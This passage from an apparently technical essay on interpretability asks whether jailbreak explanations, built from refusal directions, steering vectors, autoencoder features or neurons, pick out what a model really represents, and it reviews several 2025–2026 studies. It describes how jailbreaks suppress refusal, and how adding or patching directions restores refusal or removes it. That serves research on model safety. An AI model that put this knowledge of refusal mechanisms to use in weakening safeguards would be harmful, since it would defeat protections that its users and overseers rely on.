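Multiplicity doesn't threaten claims of control at all. In the five-patch example, it is true of both {A} and {B} that they restore refusal.

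Claims that a model uses a feature are harder to support, because a model can respond to a signal that plays little part in its normal behaviour. Arditi and colleagues made a model refuse a question about yoga by adding the refusal direction, but this is poor evidence of how the model normally handles such questions. A better test is to rerun the plain request, which the model refuses, with the feature set to its value from the jailbreak. If the refusal disappears, the model was relying on the feature. If the model still refuses, the feature may be irrelevant, or another mechanism may have compensated for the change.

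Having many equally minimal explanations most undermines claims about what a model represents, because saying that a feature represents something implies that no other feature fits the description equally well. Restoring refusal doesn't show which of several features fits best, or even whether a feature represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues had to ask their models whether a request was harmful before they could distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction.

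### Directions that later layers ignore

For steering vectors, there is a mathematical argument that rivals are unavoidable. It comes from Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and $o(h)$ the model's logits, its raw scores for every possible next token. If an analyst adds a vector $v$ at a low strength $\alpha$, then

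$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv$$

where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how quickly each logit changes with each activation. Now suppose the later layers ignore some direction $n$, so that $Jn=0$. Then

$$J(v+n)=Jv+Jn=Jv$$

and the vectors $v$ and $v+n$ have the same effect. The ignored directions make up the *null space* of $J$. If there is even one, infinitely many vectors are tied, because the analyst can add any amount of it.

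For example, if a network has two activations and its output equals the first, then $J=(1\;\;0)$. Adding $(2,0)$, $(2,10)$ or $(2,-10)$ to the activations raises the output by exactly 2. The last two vectors point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.92, but no test of the output could tell them apart.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue that transforming the activations and reversing the transformation in the next layer's weights would change the vector but not the output. They acknowledge that this argument has no practical relevance to a model whose weights are fixed.

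Looking for minimal explanations removes some of the null-space ambiguity. In the example, $(2,0)$ is the shortest vector that raises the output by 2. Similarly, a subset-minimal set never includes a patch that has no effect in any combination. But if a dictionary contained one feature along $(2,0)$ and another along $(2,10)$, patching either one alone would work, so each would be a smallest explanation.

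### Whether the experiments confirm it

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for a professional email and a text to a friend. They found that adding a random perpendicular direction to the vector barely changed the answers' scores on the trait, even for prompts with new topics and genres. They also report that two nearly opposite vectors had similar effects.

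These experiments don't test the derivation very directly. If the added directions had no effect on the later layers, the logits would not have changed. But the directions moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vectors did. Venkatesh and Kurapath compare this to turbulence in a steady wind, because a random direction disturbs many logits but doesn't push the text consistently towards any trait. That may be right, but it is a different claim, namely that the outputs changed in ways the trait score didn't capture.

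The linear approximation is also doubtful at the strengths people use for steering. If the output in the example were $h_1+0.1h_2^2$, the Jacobian at $h_2=0$ would still be $(1\;\;0)$. But adding $(2,10)$ there would raise the output by 12 instead of the 2 given by the linear approximation. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check the null space directly.

The Jacobian also depends on the prompt, so two vectors are fully equivalent only if the direction in which they differ has no effect on the output for *any* prompt. According to the paper, the output is sensitive to about 139 of 2,048 dimensions in Qwen and 57 of 4,096 in Llama. If those dimensions were completely different for each prompt, 15 prompts would cover all of Qwen's and 72 all of Llama's, so every direction would affect the output on some prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the prompts share the same sensitive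 dimensions, but this needs measuring.

The most serious doubt is whether the steering did anything. Two vectors that both leave a trait unchanged will get the same score, and none of the published tables compares trait scores with and without steering. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered formality, politeness and humour, random perpendicular directions used *alone* scored 95.6% to 101.5% as high as the steering vectors. Under the null-space argument, a direction the model ignores should do nothing by itself. A random direction also has no reason to make text more formal, so the most likely explanation is that neither kind of vector had much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath had also predicted that scores under the two vectors would be highly correlated across prompts, but with ten random directions per trait, the average correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41.

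The "nearly opposite" vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, which is an angle of about 123 degrees. One of them was a principal component, the direction along which the data vary most. Its sign is arbitrary, and reversing it would have changed the similarity to +0.54.

The derivation is still correct for a linear model, and real models probably have many directions that hardly affect the output. But the refusal cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found are better evidence that steering vectors aren't unique, because the directions in those cones clearly changed whether the model refused.

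### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Jailbreak explanations usually name features from a sparse autoencoder, which adds another way for one failure to have many explanations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of a small Pythia model. The two were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

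They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the directions that detect features and once using the directions that write them back. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

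The unshared features aren't all noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

Kumar and Ahuja's Llama dictionaries were about as large as those in the 30% result. If each of their features also had an independent 30% chance of reappearing in a retrained dictionary, both features in the layer 11 explanation would reappear only 9% of the time.

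That estimate is probably too pessimistic. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in an independently trained autoencoder. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. Unstable features had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. LOCA selects patches for their effect, so it should favour stable features. But some of its puzzling patches at layer 3, such as those to a feature for full stops in text about chemical companies, look more like patches to unstable features. An analyst could train a few more autoencoders to check how stable each feature is, and report a stability score beside it.

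The features found also depend on dictionary size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction by adding information the smaller dictionary had missed, while others made it worse because they repeated information it already had.

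Features in the larger dictionaries could also be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained further autoencoders on the features, and a feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Training encourages such combinations because it rewards using few features at a time. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Describing a blue square takes two features from a dictionary of six, with one for each colour and each shape, but only one from a dictionary that has a feature for each of the nine combinations.

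Restoring the blue square takes two patches with the six-feature dictionary and one with the nine-feature dictionary, although the change to the activations is the same. The number of patches in a jailbreak explanation therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model, and so does what counts as the smallest explanation.

Autoencoders can be trained to share more features. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and an older training method that penalises the total strength of the active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used that method and smaller dictionaries, had found over 90% of features in common. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders together, with a term that rewards learning the same features.

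But agreement that comes from the training procedure is weak evidence about the model. For example, Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why another team could match features so well between layers. Performance isn't a reliable guide either. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders that behave similarly may still not learn reproducible features.

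### Neurons as a fixed vocabulary

A more radical solution is to stop using the dictionary and explain the model in terms of its own neurons. Each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own input, so one can't freely mix neurons without changing what the network computes. In this sense the neurons are fixed by the network itself, unlike an autoencoder's features, which come from a separate training run.

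The usual objection to neurons is that they respond to unrelated things. For example, a well-known neuron in one image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not "a natural unit for human understanding".

Two papers from 2026 challenge that view. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata ran preliminary audits of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, taking positive and negative activations separately, and estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations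 and what counts as one job.

Some of the apparent confusion comes from labelling neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the output. One Llama neuron is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases.

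If these findings hold, two analysts studying the same model no longer have to agree on an autoencoder, its size or its seed. They still have to choose which neurons to include in the explanation. The disjoint flipping sets that Yavuz found were sets of neurons, so the multiple explanations did not depend on a learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap also find that models recall facts through several paths, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

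An explanation can draw on many neurons. When Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by just 2.9%. This left 320 active neurons per layer for each token, which can form about 429 million groups of four. The number of neurons needed also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a test of 23 open models that allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, although they were a smaller share of its total.

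A readable neuron for harm also isn't necessarily how the model represents harm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that the selected neurons carry only some of the model's information about harm.

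### What the tied explanations have in common

Having many explanations may not matter as long as they have something in common. The model would then represent whatever they all share, and their differences would come from the method.

This works well for the null-space example, where the tied vectors $(2,0)$, $(2,10)$ and $(2,-10)$ share the same first coordinate, the only part that affects the output. It also fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features differ between training runs but reflect the same low-dimensional structure. If a concept occupies a plane, one dictionary might describe it with features pointing north and east, and another with features pointing north-east and north-west. Both pairs span the plane equally well.

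The defence is less convincing for flipping sets. {A} and {B} have no patches in common, so they can share only an effect. If both strengthen the same signal later in the network, that signal is a reasonable candidate for what the model represents. But if the only effect they share is that the model refuses, the defence gives no evidence that the model represents harm, since every flipping set restores refusal by definition.

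In some cases the defence discards what an analyst wants to know. The harmfulness and refusal directions can both make a model refuse harmless requests, so they are equivalent if that shared effect is the only criterion.

So the shared content depends on what the analyst measures. If the two-dimensional example had a second output equal to the second activation, the vectors $(2,0)$ and $(2,10)$ would have different effects and would no longer be tied. To draw conclusions about harm, an analyst should therefore require equivalent patches to match on more than refusal, including the model's judgements of harm and its answers to related requests.

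### If any map is allowed

An analyst who says that two explanations share the content "harm" needs a method for translating activations into content. If the method is flexible enough, the analyst can find almost any content in the activations.

*Causal abstraction* is a formal account of such translations. An analyst uses an *alignment map* to match each variable in a proposed algorithm to part of the network's activations. The analyst then tests the match by swapping activations between inputs, as Méloux and colleagues did. If the match passes every test, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

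Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, *any* algorithm for a task passes it on *any* network that solves the task. The assumptions are fairly mild:

- one could list all the possible inputs, as one can with text;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- every layer can produce every output;
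- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each layer still contains all the information in the input. A sufficiently powerful map can compute from the activations what the algorithm would do, then find new activations that make the network give that answer, so the map performs the computation that the analyst attributes to the network.

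In practice, the maps can match an algorithm to a network that can't do the task. On the naming task described earlier, Sutter and colleagues used a non-linear map to match an algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. They matched it less accurately to trained models too small to have learned the task. Flexible maps can also hide where a computation happens. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps lost accuracy in the third layer, which suggested that the relevant variables were easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

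An analyst with such a map could translate both {A} and {B} into "harm", or just as easily into "code". The shared-content defence therefore works only if the analyst limits which maps are allowed before looking at the results.

Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which avoids the worst of the problem. On the naming task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's. LOCA's patches are also less prone to this problem than an unrestricted map, because each one copies a single value along a single direction. But allowing only linear maps assumes that models store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models store some concepts non-linearly.

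They also point out that the perfect map in their proof is an extreme case of overfitting, so testing maps on new inputs might expose bad ones. Ordinary held-out examples aren't enough, because the maps for untrained models passed that test. Testing the map on different kinds of prompt would be more convincing, as would running the same analysis on an untrained model to see whether it fails there.

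This method can test whether the model represented the firearms jailbreak request as similar to a question about code. An analyst could look for the code feature in several retrained dictionaries, then ask the jailbroken model whether the request concerns programming, with and without the patch. If the patch changes the answer for this and other jailbreaks, the code interpretation becomes much more plausible. The analyst should also look for another flipping set at layer 11 that restores refusal without changing the answer about programming. If one exists, the model can refuse while still treating the request as code, so the resemblance to code can't be the whole reason it complied.
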